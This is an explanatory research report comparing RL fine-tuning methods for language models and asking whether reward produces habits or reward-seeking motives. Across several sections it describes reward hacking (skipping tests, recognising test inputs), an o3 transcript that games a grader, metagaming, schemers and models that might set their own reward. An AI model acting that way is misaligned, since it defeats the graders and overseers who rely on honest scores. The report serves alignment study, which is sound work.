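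A better objective doesn't guarantee a better model. Zhang and Ranganath trained 2.8-billion-parameter models and found that RLHF with PPO fell well short of the win rate it would reach if its objective were fully optimised, even when a perfect judge replaced the learned reward model. SFT on preferred answers had a lower optimal win rate but came close to reaching it. Across their RL runs, how well training minimised the loss was a better predictor of win rate than the choice of objective.

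### Whether DPO is reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as "RL-free". *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also places it outside the policy-gradient family, because it trains on fixed pairs and gives up on-policy exploration. Lambert, too, considers offline data a core difference between DPO and RL methods. In *RLHF without RL*, Panchenko questions whether even RLHF counts as RL, since new information from people enters only through the supervised training of the reward model.

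If RL means learning from the results of a model's own current behavior, online DPO is RL but offline DPO isn't. If RL means maximising expected reward under a KL penalty, both are RL when the assumptions above hold. We therefore can't infer what motives DPO produces from whether it is called RL, especially since its first on-policy step is a policy-gradient step.

The source of the pairs matters more. In online training, the coding model might begin to reason about its grader halfway through a run and pass more tests because of it, which would reinforce that reasoning. A fixed set of pairs can't include outputs in which the model uses a strategy it developed after the pairs were collected. But the set can include outputs in which another model reasoned about a grader, and if judges preferred those outputs, DPO would favour that reasoning too.

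### What the implicit reward is

The subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to an implicit reward. This is a log-ratio that an analyst computes by running two models on the same text and comparing their probabilities. Any language model, including one that has had only SFT, has an implicit reward relative to any reference that gives the text a non-zero probability. The mathematics therefore doesn't imply that a DPO-trained model contains a representation of reward and uses it to choose what to write.

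The same policy has different implicit rewards when it is compared with a different reference model. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04. The table compares its implicit rewards relative to the original model with those relative to a model that gives each answer a probability of one third.

| Answer | True reward | Implicit reward, original reference | Implicit reward, uniform reference |
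|---|---|---|---|
| First (wrong) | 0 | −0.41 | −0.04 |
| Second (right) | 1 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Third (wrong) | 0 | −0.41 | −1.01 |

The implicit rewards measured relative to the original model equal the true rewards minus a constant. When they are measured relative to the uniform model, the rewards for the two wrong answers differ by almost a full point, although the grader gave both answers the same reward. Both columns describe the same trained model, which uses neither reference when it generates an answer.

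The log-ratio can still contain information about quality, as the Hamiltonian-cycle test shows. But the model in that test never produced a right answer, so an accurate implicit reward doesn't mean the model acts to obtain it. A model could represent its grader's standards internally, but the log-ratio can't show whether it does.

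## Where the equivalences stop holding

On fresh samples, the first step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is a REINFORCE step, and so is the first step of DPO if the rewards are win rates. But training runs last for hundreds or thousands of steps, and not every method uses fresh samples. Over a whole run, the result depends on where the training text came from, how recently it was written, how the algorithm handles failures, and how it divides credit within a rollout.

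### Text the model didn't write

Suppose a programmer writes a patch y* and the trainer uses it for SFT. The gradient is ∇log π(y*), which we can rewrite as an average over the model's own outputs:

∇log π(y*) = Σ π(y) [1(y = y*)/π(y)] ∇log π(y).

Here 1(y = y*) is 1 if the output is the programmer's patch and 0 otherwise. *On the Generalization of SFT* interprets this as a policy gradient in which reproducing the demonstration gets a reward of 1/π(y*) and any other output gets 0. The reward 1/π(y*) is the factor 1/p from the section on filtered behavior cloning, for a grader that accepts only y*.

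In the three-answer example, a demonstration of the third answer, which has probability 0.1, gets a reward of 10. The update to the logits is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), ten times what a reward of 1 would give. A demonstration with a probability of one in a million would get a reward of a million. Unlike a normal grader's reward, this one depends on the model as well as the output, and it shrinks as the model learns.

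The paper attributes unstable training and poor generalisation to this weighting. But the large weights are offset by how rarely they apply, since the model would write a one-in-a-million text only once in a million samples. The average is still an ordinary SFT gradient, and its components with respect to one token's logits never exceed 1 in magnitude. In practice, SFT strongly raises the probability of text the model would almost never write, while a policy gradient barely changes it.

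The paper's remedy is to apply the probability weighting described earlier to each token. After training on 100,000 worked math solutions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 37.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 23.6% after plain SFT and 21.3% before training. On AIME 2024 competition problems, plain SFT lowered the score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while the weighted version raised it to 8.6%. The remedy may work best when the model already assigns the demonstrations fairly high probability, which would fit Zhu, Su and colleagues' poor results on a small set of medical questions.

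### Forgetting

The source of the training text also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, and ran each method dozens of times with different settings. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO models scored nearly as well as before on unrelated benchmarks, while SFT models scored worse than before, especially after training on mathematics.

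The best predictor of forgetting was KL(original‖trained), measured on prompts from the new task. The paper tested this further with a small network that is shown a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity (even or odd), so each image has several correct answers. A curve based on this divergence alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. For the language models, the figure was 71%.

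SFT forgot less than RL when its labels were the correct answers closest to the original network's own distribution, and it matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting when its training data came from an RL-trained model. Negative weights made little difference. On the chemistry questions, training only on the current model's correct samples behaved like GRPO. SimPO, an offline method that also lowers the probability of wrong answers written by another model, behaved like SFT.

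In the earlier bug example, 30% of the original model's attempts were real repairs, 10% recognised the test inputs and 60% failed. Among policies that pass 99% of the time, the closest to the original keeps the three-to-one ratio of repairs to test recognition and has a KL(trained‖original) of 0.86. Small gradient steps, which widened the ratio to about 24 to one, give a divergence of 1.02. If SFT instead teaches the model to write one particular outside patch 99% of the time, and the original model would have written that patch once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.6.

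*RL's Razor* also proves that policy gradient converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(trained‖original), but the proof assumes idealised conditions. In the bug example, ordinary gradient ascent ends up near that policy without reaching it.

Lambert argues in *Lecture 10* that RL can forget less than SFT because a language model's policy has many peaks, and RL can move one and leave the others where they were. SFT's direction of KL divergence favours covering every likely output, which might suggest that SFT would forget less, but that intuition assumes a policy with a single peak.

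The lecture also describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned visual navigation using compass directions and was then tested on left and right. Accuracy under the changed rule started at 80.8%. RL raised it to 91.8%, and SFT cut it to 1.3%.

### Fresh samples

A fixed set of accepted samples contains only what the initial model wrote. A training run that keeps resampling can reinforce behavior that the initial model almost never produced, because each update changes the outputs in the next batch.

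Suppose the coding model opens the test files in one attempt in 1,000, and in one in 1,000 of those attempts it also writes code that recognises the test inputs. It does both in one attempt in a million, so a batch of 8,000 rollouts has less than a 1% chance of containing an attempt that does both. Suppose also that opening the test files doubles the chance of passing, mostly because it helps the model make real repairs, and that training changes only how often the model opens them. Each full round of reweighting then doubles the odds that the model opens the files.

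After ten rounds, the model opens the test files in half its attempts. Code that recognizes the test inputs now appears in one rollout in 2,000, so a batch of 8,000 contains about four examples to reinforce. One round of filtering on the first model's samples would have left the behavior at one in 500,000. Each step only reweighted the current model's outputs, but the result is far from what the first model usually did. This matters for "The argument that reweighting produces only habits".

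A KL penalty would hold such a run closer to its starting point, but Lambert reports that developers of tool-using agents have been dropping it. The GLM-5 team removed it to speed up RL, and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have none. Lambert helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. In TMax, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final version omits it. These developers worry more about the gap between the model being trained and the copy that generates its rollouts, because that gap can grow during long agent tasks.

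Fresh sampling can also lose good behavior. In the problem Huang and colleagues constructed, REINFORCE makes the best response exponentially rare, whereas 25 samples from a frozen copy of the starting model would include it about 99% of the time. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal reward also allows the collapse.

One proposed remedy is to use a stronger penalty and repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy. This provably works efficiently for policies built on fixed, pretrained features.

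### What failures add

RFT discards failed answers, which hurts performance surprisingly little when the model keeps producing many new correct ones. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model answered each of 1,024 problems four times. RAFT, an online form of RFT, trained only on the correct answers, and RAFT++ added PPO's importance ratios and clipping. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

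| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++'s outputs had lost variety more quickly, which left it with fewer new solutions to reinforce. When Xiong and colleagues raised PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, the Llama model kept more variety and did better late in training.

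Training on wrong answers can also do harm. The REINFORCE runs used rewards of 1 and −1 with no baseline, so if all four answers to a problem were wrong, the update pushed down the probability of all four. If the model never solves a problem, these updates average to zero over fresh samples and only add noise. Removing problems with four wrong answers from each batch improved REINFORCE markedly, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores these problems.

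One of their own tests fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives an all-wrong group zero weight, yet adding that step to REINFORCE didn't improve its reward.

In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that negative feedback is essential, but their evidence comes mostly from the smallest of their three models. They trained the models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, using either normal GRPO or a version that sets every negative advantage to zero. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, normal GRPO raised average accuracy on five English-language mathematics benchmarks from 19.8% to 25.6%, while the positive-only version lowered it to 17.0%. Normal GRPO beat the positive-only version by only 1.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.3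 points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

RAFT did even worse on that model, averaging 8.7%. But Carrino and colleagues describe RAFT as training on the highest-scoring answer to each problem, and that answer could be wrong if all eight attempts failed.

Failed outputs are more valuable when a trainer takes many steps on the same samples, but they are also more dangerous, because negative weights can grow out of control. Le Roux and colleagues designed Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) for this situation. It gives successes the plain SFT weight and multiplies each failure's weight by π/π_old, capped at 1. Once a failed output is a tenth as likely as when the model wrote it, the push against it is a tenth as strong.

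"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" compares ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a fixed set of 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems. REINFORCE without off-policy correction improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs had no answer in the required format. The paper's own method, TOPR, kept improving and also beat supervised fine-tuning on the successes alone. Fine-tuning on successes pulls the model towards the successful part of the old data, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples.

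The balance between successes and failures also mattered. With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline of c gives each success a weight of 1 − c and each failure a weight of −(1 + c). Accuracy was highest when successes made up about 10–20% of the total absolute weight. The usual baseline, the average reward, always gives successes half. If half the samples are correct, the average reward is 0, and a baseline of 0.6 would lower the successes' share to 20%.

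Le Roux and colleagues also ran several rounds with resampling. For each problem they kept only one correct solution and filled the rest of the batch with failures. Accuracy on the school mathematics test reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled solutions uniformly.

### Credit within a rollout

Most of the methods discussed so far give every token in a rollout the same weight. Other RL methods can combine parts of different rollouts and infer that an untried combination would do well. Suppose an agent has seen three episodes:

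- s2 → s3, with a high reward of 1
- s1 → s4, with a medium reward of 0.5
- s1 → s2 → s5, with a low reward of 0

*Q-learning* estimates, for each action in each state, the reward the agent would get if it acted as well as possible afterwards. Its estimate for going from s2 to s3 is 1. Its estimate for going from s1 to s2 is the highest estimate at s2, which is also 1. This is higher than the 0.5 for going from s1 to s4, so the agent will try s1 → s2 → s3, a route it has never taken.

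REINFORCE weights whole episodes as they happened. From s1, the agent has earned 0.5 by going to s4 and nothing by going to s2, so the update makes s4 more likely. Filtered SFT on the two best episodes does the same. Both methods have to sample s1 → s2 → s3 before they can reinforce it, and each update towards s4 makes sampling that path less likely. With either method, the agent does learn from the first episode to continue to s3 when it reaches s2.

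The kind of value network PPO uses falls in between. If it predicts the average reward from each state, it predicts 0.5 for s2, so going to s2 looks exactly as good as going to s4. Once the policy has learned to choose s3 from s2, the prediction for s2 rises, and going there looks better.

Q-learning can make this inference because two of the episodes pass through the same state. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, and two long rollouts rarely reach exactly the same one. To make the inference, a value network would have to assign the same value to half-finished patches that are equally promising but worded differently. It is unclear how much this inference helps in long tasks. This inference can't explain differences between GRPO and RFT, because neither method makes it.

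### GRPO and RFT on the same prompts

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares GRPO and RFT using the same prompts and the same checker. The problems are synthetic. One might ask the model to take the even numbers from 10 to 80, square them, and find the median. A program computes the correct integer, so checking is exact.

Both methods trained only a small set of weights added to Qwen3-4B-Base, which had an accuracy of 67.3% before training. For RFT, the original model answered each prompt 192 times, and training used only the correct answers. GRPO ran for 300 steps, with 64 fresh rollouts at each step. RFT was tuned by searching 27 combinations of settings and prompt sets, while GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work. One of the three sets of training prompts, the curated set, contained the prompts that the original model solved one to seven times in eight attempts.

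| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

RFT hardly changed the model's accuracy, so GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as its total gain over the original model. Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated prompts came from hard problems. The original model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the RFT models 23–30% and the GRPO models 41–58%. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that RFT kept from the mixed prompts were for hard problems. RFT pools the accepted samples, which weights each prompt by its success rate, so easy prompts dominated its training. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the samples per prompt might have narrowed the gap.

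RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set. Before training, Chaudhry had predicted that the curated prompts would let RFT recover most of GRPO's lead, because GRPO already ignores groups in which all the answers get the same reward.

Three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts, each sampling from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The other 7.7 could come from learning from failures, refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate or more rollouts. GRPO had 19,200 rollouts on the curated prompts and single-round RFT had 14,016, but the numbers were equal on the other two sets. In single runs with other rewards, GRPO reached only 63.7% with rewards for the answer's format and 47.7% with random rewards, so the gain did depend on rewarding correct answers.

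The study covers one synthetic task and one original model, with three training runs for each combination of method and prompts. Evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points, which is only slightly less than the 3.2-point gain from resampling. On a harder test set, between 20% and 55% of the GRPO models' answers hit the length limit, so that comparison is uninformative. The results don't contradict Xiong and colleagues, because their filtered methods resampled in every iteration and used thousands of times as many problems.

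### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether current RL gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at what they could already do, an effect often called *sharpening*. Chaudhry's results look like sharpening. With random sampling, a single attempt succeeded 42.5% of the time before training and 70–77% after GRPO. But given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the original model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models 95.7–96.7%. Chaudhry cites a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues that also found sharpening. Chaudhry also reports that Zhu, Xia and colleagues found that reinforcing only correct answers improves single attempts but reduces success over many attempts, while penalising only wrong answers often matches GRPO.

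The 64-attempt test could hardly have revealed new abilities, since the original model missed only two problems. A model with 64 tries at an integer answer can also sometimes be right through luck or faulty reasoning.

In the earlier sections' results with repeated attempts at each problem, Kruszewski and colleagues' GRPO-trained prover did worse than its original model, but Tajwar and colleagues' MaxRL models mostly did better than theirs.

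Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle it has every ability from the start. But a behavior that appears once in a million attempts almost certainly won't show up in 64. If training makes that behavior common, as in the example of the test files, it will look new in a comparison at 64 attempts, even though training only reweighted the model's outputs.

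Whether this happens depends on how long the run lasts and whether the intermediate steps earn reward. Chaudhry trained for 300 steps on at most 100 prompts, which is a weak test of what a long run on varied tasks can do.

### The methods side by side

The table describes each method as developers usually run it. In the credit column, "whole output" means every token gets the same weight, apart from clipping, KL penalties and adjustments for length.

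| Method | Who wrote the samples | Sign of weights | How often samples are refreshed | Credit assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | People or another model | Positive | Never | Whole output |
| Single-round RFT | The starting model | Positive or zero | Never | Whole output |
| Online RFT, including RAFT | The current model | Positive or zero | Every round | Whole output |
| RWR | A recent version of the model | Positive or zero | Every round | Whole output |
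| AWR | Several recent versions | Positive | Every round | Each action, using a value function |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | The current model | Both | Every step | Whole output |
| GRPO | The current or a very recent version | Both | Every batch | Whole output |
| PPO | The current or a very recent version | Both | Every batch | Each token, using a value network |
| TOPR | An earlier version | Both, with negative weights that fade | Every round, or never | Whole output |
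| Offline DPO | Often other models | Both, in pairs | Never | Whole output |
| Online DPO | A recent version of the model | Both, in pairs | Every round | Whole output |
| Q-learning | Any source | None, since it fits value estimates | Optional | Each action, combining different episodes |

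## What counts as a reward-seeking motive and what as a habit

Two coding models could come out of the same GRPO run with the same pass rate, one because it fixes bugs and the other because it works out what the test script will accept. We need definitions that let us use evidence to tell these models apart before we can say which kind a training method tends to produce.

### Two definitions

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, if the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward. The Qwen Team's test that required a typo gives a coding model this kind of choice. Turner's definition is only about choices, so a reward optimizer need not contain any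 representation of reward.

Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. They count evaluations and deployment monitors as graders too. By this definition, a model's reward-seeking can vary with the setting. It might try to satisfy the user in ordinary chat but reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training.

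The two definitions classify some agents differently. In the video game CoastRunners, an RL agent learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Its choices within that game fit Turner's definition, but Højmark and colleagues exclude it because it doesn't know that a grader exists. Another model might put double quotation marks around text in its Python code because it thinks the grader likes them (Python treats single and double marks alike), but never break a program to please the grader. That model is somewhat reward-seeking, but it isn't a reward optimizer, because it never gives up the task.

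*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that looks like both a reward-seeking motive and a habit. A user asked a model partway through OpenAI's o3 training for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. This is one hand-picked transcript, so it doesn't show that the model does this reliably, which Turner's definition requires.

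### Habits

In this report, a *reinforced habit* is a disposition that training strengthened because it earned reward, and that doesn't depend on beliefs about reward. Psychologists use the word "habit" more narrowly. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes their two standard tests, which start with an animal that has learned to press a lever for food. Experimenters either let the animal eat its fill, so that the food loses its value, or give it food whether or not it presses. If the animal then presses less, its pressing was goal-directed, and if it presses as much as before, psychologists suspect a habit.

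A model that fixes bugs could be goal-directed in the psychologists' sense, in that it would look for another repair if it found that its usual one no longer stopped the program from crashing. But its bug-fixing is still a reinforced habit if new beliefs about the grader would not change how it fixes bugs. A reinforced habit can therefore be flexible and competent, and it can also involve pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

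### The agent that ran right

The coin-collecting agent mentioned earlier, the standard example of an unintended goal, comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it with PPO on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles. The coin is the only source of reward, and in training it was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

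In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with coins in random places. Their agent collected the coin in 59.1% of levels, while a policy that blindly moved right collected it in 55.5%. They attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent had the coin in view behind it but jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

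The agent could have been heading for the wall instead of just moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. PPO's value network gave its highest predictions when the agent was just in front of the wall. So the policy and value networks had learned different proxies for the coin from the same rewards.

The agent isn't a reward optimizer, because it runs past the reward and nothing suggests that it represents a grader. It isn't reward hacking either, because reward hacking means scoring well on a flawed reward, and this agent scores badly on a reward that matched what its designers wanted.

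More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. This works because an agent that only runs right misses some reward in such levels. Højmark and colleagues point out that the remedy may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts its grader gets full reward however varied the tasks are, so training never penalizes it.

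### Reward hacking and metagaming

Reward hacking is a behavior, and reward-seeking is one possible reason for it. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always adds a marker that makes the test program skip difficult tests. This is reward hacking, but it can be a narrow habit. Suppose the model came to believe that the grader now rejects any submission with skipped tests. A reward-seeker would stop skipping them, while a model with the habit would continue and lose the reward. The model with the habit isn't a reward optimizer either, because it doesn't reliably choose whatever earns reward. A reward-seeker may never cheat if it expects the grader to notice.

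The difference matters outside training. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a capable reward-seeker has reason to invent ways of getting reward when new opportunities appear. A collection of habits tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to produce strategies without precedent in those tasks.

A model can reason about its graders and then ignore or even defy them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. For example, a coding model is metagaming if it wonders whether hidden tests will run after it submits its patch, even if no such tests exist. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found such reasoning alongside both good and bad behavior. Conversely, a reward-seeker doesn't have to metagame if the task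 description already says how the work will be graded, and it may act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

### Reward as an end and as a means

A *terminal* reward-seeker values reward or approval for its own sake. An *instrumental* one wants it as a means to something else. It might aim for high scores, for example, so that training doesn't change its other goals. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both, because the two behave alike as long as someone is grading and the grade has consequences the model cares about.

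Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), published by the safety group Redwood Research, describes "honest tests" that could distinguish a model that cares only about reward in the current episode from one that wants reward as a route to deployment. Developers give the model full control of its own training process inside an isolated container and tell it the truth about the situation. The model can then expect that it may not be deployed if it misbehaves. A model that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum anyway, while one that wants to be deployed should refuse. The result means little if the model doesn't believe the offer is real, which Mallen thinks is quite likely.

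Mallen places reward-seekers in a wider class of *fitness-seekers*. These want influence over the deployed model's behavior, or something that closely causes it, for its own sake. Mallen distinguishes three:

- A seeker of reward on the episode wants a high score for the whole rollout.
- A seeker of return on the action wants the rewards that follow its current action, with later ones discounted. If the only reward comes at the end of the rollout, as is usual for language models, it behaves just like a seeker of reward on the episode.
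- A seeker of deployment influence wants to be the model that developers deploy, and will give up reward now if that helps.

A deployment-influence seeker would refuse the bait in an honest test, so it is not a reward optimizer. It is still reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' broad sense when it adapts its behavior to please evaluators. Mallen's class excludes *schemers*, which want deployment as a means to some long-term goal, and rote behavior, such as writing in the expected answers to faulty tests.

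### A table, a question and a role

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe a motivation to seek X as a pattern in the model that favours actions it believes will lead to X. They acknowledge that this fits any system, because we can always take X to be the action the system in fact produces. A lookup table that lists a good action for every situation in training would then have a motive for every entry, but we can't use these motives to predict anything about situations missing from the table. Turner's definition could make the table a reward optimizer, if its entries choose reward wherever reward and task conflict. Under Højmark and colleagues' definition, the table isn't reward-seeking, because it has no beliefs about a grader on which its entries could depend.

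Suppose training has strengthened a model's tendency to begin every task by asking "What would the grader want?", even when it believes nobody is grading. Asking the question is then a reinforced habit. The model is also reward-seeking if the answer determines what it writes, but not if it writes the code it would have written anyway.

A disposition can therefore be a habit in how it arose and a motive in what it responds to. Turner, who expects reward to be at most a secondary motive, describes how this could happen. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the eating, and the person becomes more likely to act for the sake of reward. Likewise, in the example of the bug with five passing attempts, the attempt that reasoned about the grader received the same positive weight as the real repairs.

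A model might also imitate a person who wants good grades, since its original training text contains many such people. If a user asks for a story about an anxious student, the character will care about grades, but this isn't reward-seeking, because new beliefs about the model's own grader won't change the plot. It becomes reward-seeking if the model plays the student during its own coding tasks and lets its beliefs about the test script decide what it writes. A model can learn such a role without RL. Researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned pretrained models on about 150 million tokens of documents describing a fictional Claude driven to maximize reward. A model that took up this role would have learned it from text, with no grader scoring its outputs.

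### Changing what the model believes

Good performance in training doesn't show which of these cases applies, a problem that Langosco and colleagues compare to inferring a person's goals from their actions. Written reasoning provides clues, but a model may act on beliefs it doesn't mention, and its stated reasons may not match what it does.

A counterfactual test changes only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. For example, experimenters could convince one copy of a model that the grader rewards double quotation marks and another copy that it rewards single ones. They would then measure the gap, which is the percentage of the first copy's programs that use double marks minus the same percentage for the second copy.

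A gap alone doesn't prove reward-seeking, because a model that wants to please users might conclude that they share the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer* and encountered it in preliminary experiments. Mallen describes an extreme form, an assistant that intends to follow instructions but has come to believe that users want whatever gets rewarded. To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues also instil the belief that users, or the developers, prefer the opposite of what the grader rewards. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for four idealised models.

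| Model | Beliefs about the grader only | Users want the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Writes what the grader rewards | 100 | 100 |
| Writes what users want, and by default assumes the grader shares their taste | 100 | −100 |
| Always writes double marks | 0 | 0 |
| Asks what the grader wants, then ignores the answer | 0 | 0 |

The experimenters must describe only what each party prefers. If they also described models that obey graders, a model could imitate those descriptions, as with the fictional Claude.

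A positive gap in the second column shows that the grader influences the model more than the users do on that kind of task. It doesn't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, or how it would behave elsewhere. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the more basic objection that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The test partly avoids this problem because it measures a change in behavior, but experimenters still have to decide what the model believes.

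A gap of zero is harder to interpret, and animal researchers face the same difficulty. Turner and Balleine (2023; K. M. Turner, not the essayist) note in *Stimulus control of habits* that tests can confirm goal-directed control but that no comparable test for habits has been established. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions can look like habits if an experiment doesn't lower the value of the outcome enough. Likewise, if a model writes the same code after experimenters try to change its beliefs, it may be acting from habit, or it may not have adopted the new beliefs.

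## The argument that reweighting produces only habits

In 2022, Turner and Ringer argued from the training algorithm alone that if reward is only a number that scales an update, nothing about RL makes a model want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the fuller argument, and Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* restates its core in plainer language.

### The premises

Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests pleasure, and proposes "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin, and each press makes the AI more likely to repeat what it has just done. While the AI works, it is presumably processing the trash and the bin, so the presses strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the picture, grab it". Suppose the AI then learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Pressing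 would only make it press the button more often in future, and nothing in its training so far has led it to pursue that outcome.

Ringer describes the process from the model's point of view, as if it were conscious. The model wakes up in some environment with no memories, takes a series of actions and falls unconscious. It then wakes up again with no memories, slightly more inclined to some actions than before. It never experiences a reward. Ringer concludes that people should think of RL as selection rather than incentive.

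Together, the two essays support an argument with four premises:

1. Reward affects the model only as a weight on the update.
2. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the sampled output.
3. The model need not observe its reward.
4. Training can't directly strengthen a motive that never influences a sampled output.

By this argument, there is no default reason to expect RL to produce a reward-seeker. If the coding model passes its tests by finding bugs, the update strengthens bug-finding. Training could strengthen a wish to please the grader only if the model first acted on that wish.

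Turner disputes the common expectation that training will produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced humans, who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

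Theorems also show that some RL algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that the conditions for these theorems don't hold in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Reward doesn't reinforce actions the AI never takes, just as a person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been.

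Turner's conclusion is narrower than the essay's title suggests, since it allows for a secondary desire for reward. In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't plan using a separate model of the environment. GRPO belongs to the same family, so the essay still applies to most RL on language models.

Turner restated the case more forcefully in 2024, writing that reward in PPO basically controls the learning rate for each sampled action, and that nobody had ever used RL to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. The second claim is harder to defend now that Højmark and colleagues have found that a tendency to side with the grader trends upward during RL training.

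### What the update strengthens

The claim that reward enters only as a weight restates the REINFORCE formula. The claim that the update strengthens whatever produced the output is less certain. Turner's essay originally made nearly the same claim, but in November 2022 Turner decided that it isn't true in general. The revised essay says instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

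A toy model shows why the correction matters. Suppose the coding model contains two circuits that run side by side. One repairs faults, and the other works out what the test script will accept. The network averages their probabilities, with weight m on the grader circuit and 1 − m on the repair circuit. For one particular patch, the repair circuit's probability is 0.2 and the grader circuit's is 0.4. If m is 0.1, the model writes the patch with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.22. Suppose the patch passes. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to m is

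(0.4 − 0.2)/0.22 = 0.91.

This is positive, so the update raises m. The repair circuit contributed 0.18 of the 0.22, but the update reduces its influence because the grader circuit gave the patch a higher probability. A gradient step strengthens whatever would have made the output more likely, even if something else contributed more to producing it. If both circuits had given the patch the same probability, m wouldn't have changed.

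### Motives the model doesn't act on

The toy model also weakens the claim that training can't reach an unused motive. When m is 0, the grader circuit runs but has no effect on the output. The gradient with respect to m is still (0.4 − 0.2)/0.2 = 1, so one passing patch is enough to start connecting the circuit to the output. Turner allows for this in the pizza example. Someone might predict that eating pizza will be rewarding but eat it for other reasons, and the reward that follows could link the prediction to the action. Turner regards this as only one of many directions learning could take, and thinks an agent is more likely to become a reward optimizer if it already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

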